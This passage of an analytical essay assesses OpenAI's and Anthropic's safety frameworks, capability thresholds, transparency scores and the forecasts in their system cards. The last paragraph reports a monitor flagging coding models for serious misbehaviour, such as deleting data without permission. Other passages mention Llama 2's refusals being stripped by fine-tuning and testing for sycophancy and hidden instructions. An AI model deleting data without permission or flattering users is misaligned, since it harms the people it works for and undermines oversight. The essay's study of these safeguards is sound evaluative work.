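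The evidence behind a threshold decision can be weaker than it looks. For three new biology tests, OpenAI set provisional pass marks using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that setting them was difficult. It treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological and chemical weapons without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic sometimes judges a model by comparing it with another. It concluded that Sonnet 5.5 did not reach its higher thresholds because the model was generally less capable than Opus 5.5, which had not reached them either. This saves time, but a mistake about Opus 5.5 could lead to a mistake about Sonnet 5.5.

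Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the revised framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The text is less absolute, since OpenAI can still treat newly enabled fine-tuning as a reason for a fresh assessment. But under the framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. Adler's concern is reasonable, given how cheaply researchers removed Llama 2's refusals by fine-tuning.

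Thresholds work well for the few dangers they cover, and the evidence does not support going back to twelve categories of risks described with "may" and "could". But it is risky to treat a list of thresholds as complete. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly avoided this by testing for sycophancy, distress and hidden instructions outside their frameworks. Those tests are easier to drop because no rule requires a developer to stop when a model does badly on them.

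### Outside scores and the fate of old predictions

In the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclosed about subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and the effects of use. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Anthropic scored 46, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Meta had scored 60 the year before, and the drop is consistent with its change from a long paper for Llama 3 to a short card for Llama 4. The researchers had also changed their criteria and the set of companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. The index measures disclosure, so a developer could score well with a full account of its risks that later proved wrong.

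No developer appears to have used a system card to score the warnings in its predecessor. The closest examples are narrower. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum followed up on a promise in the GPT-5 card, but that promise was a plan, not a prediction about harm. In the Astra card, OpenAI explained the limitations of two biology tests it was retiring, which amounts to a review of its methods.

Anthropic made one forecast that readers could check. In the Claude 3.7 card, it wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would require the stricter Level 3 safeguards. Three months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with them. The forecast came true, but Anthropic controlled the outcome. It applied the safeguards as a precaution before it had established that Opus 4 needed them, so the result is better evidence of the company's planning than of its ability to foresee danger.

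Comparing cards has also become harder. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because it keeps changing the test sets, the graders and its own rules. There are good reasons to make such changes, since a test that every model passes is useless. But a developer could still keep a small, secret set of old tests unchanged and run it on every new model to show the trend.

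The Astra card contains a prediction that OpenAI could check in a later card. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, a reduction of 53%. Because there were so few flags, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 30% to 69% if the two counts are treated as independent. OpenAI now monitors Astra in real use, inside and outside the company, and has the records to check the prediction. It would be wrong if the true reduction on comparable internal work were only 10%.
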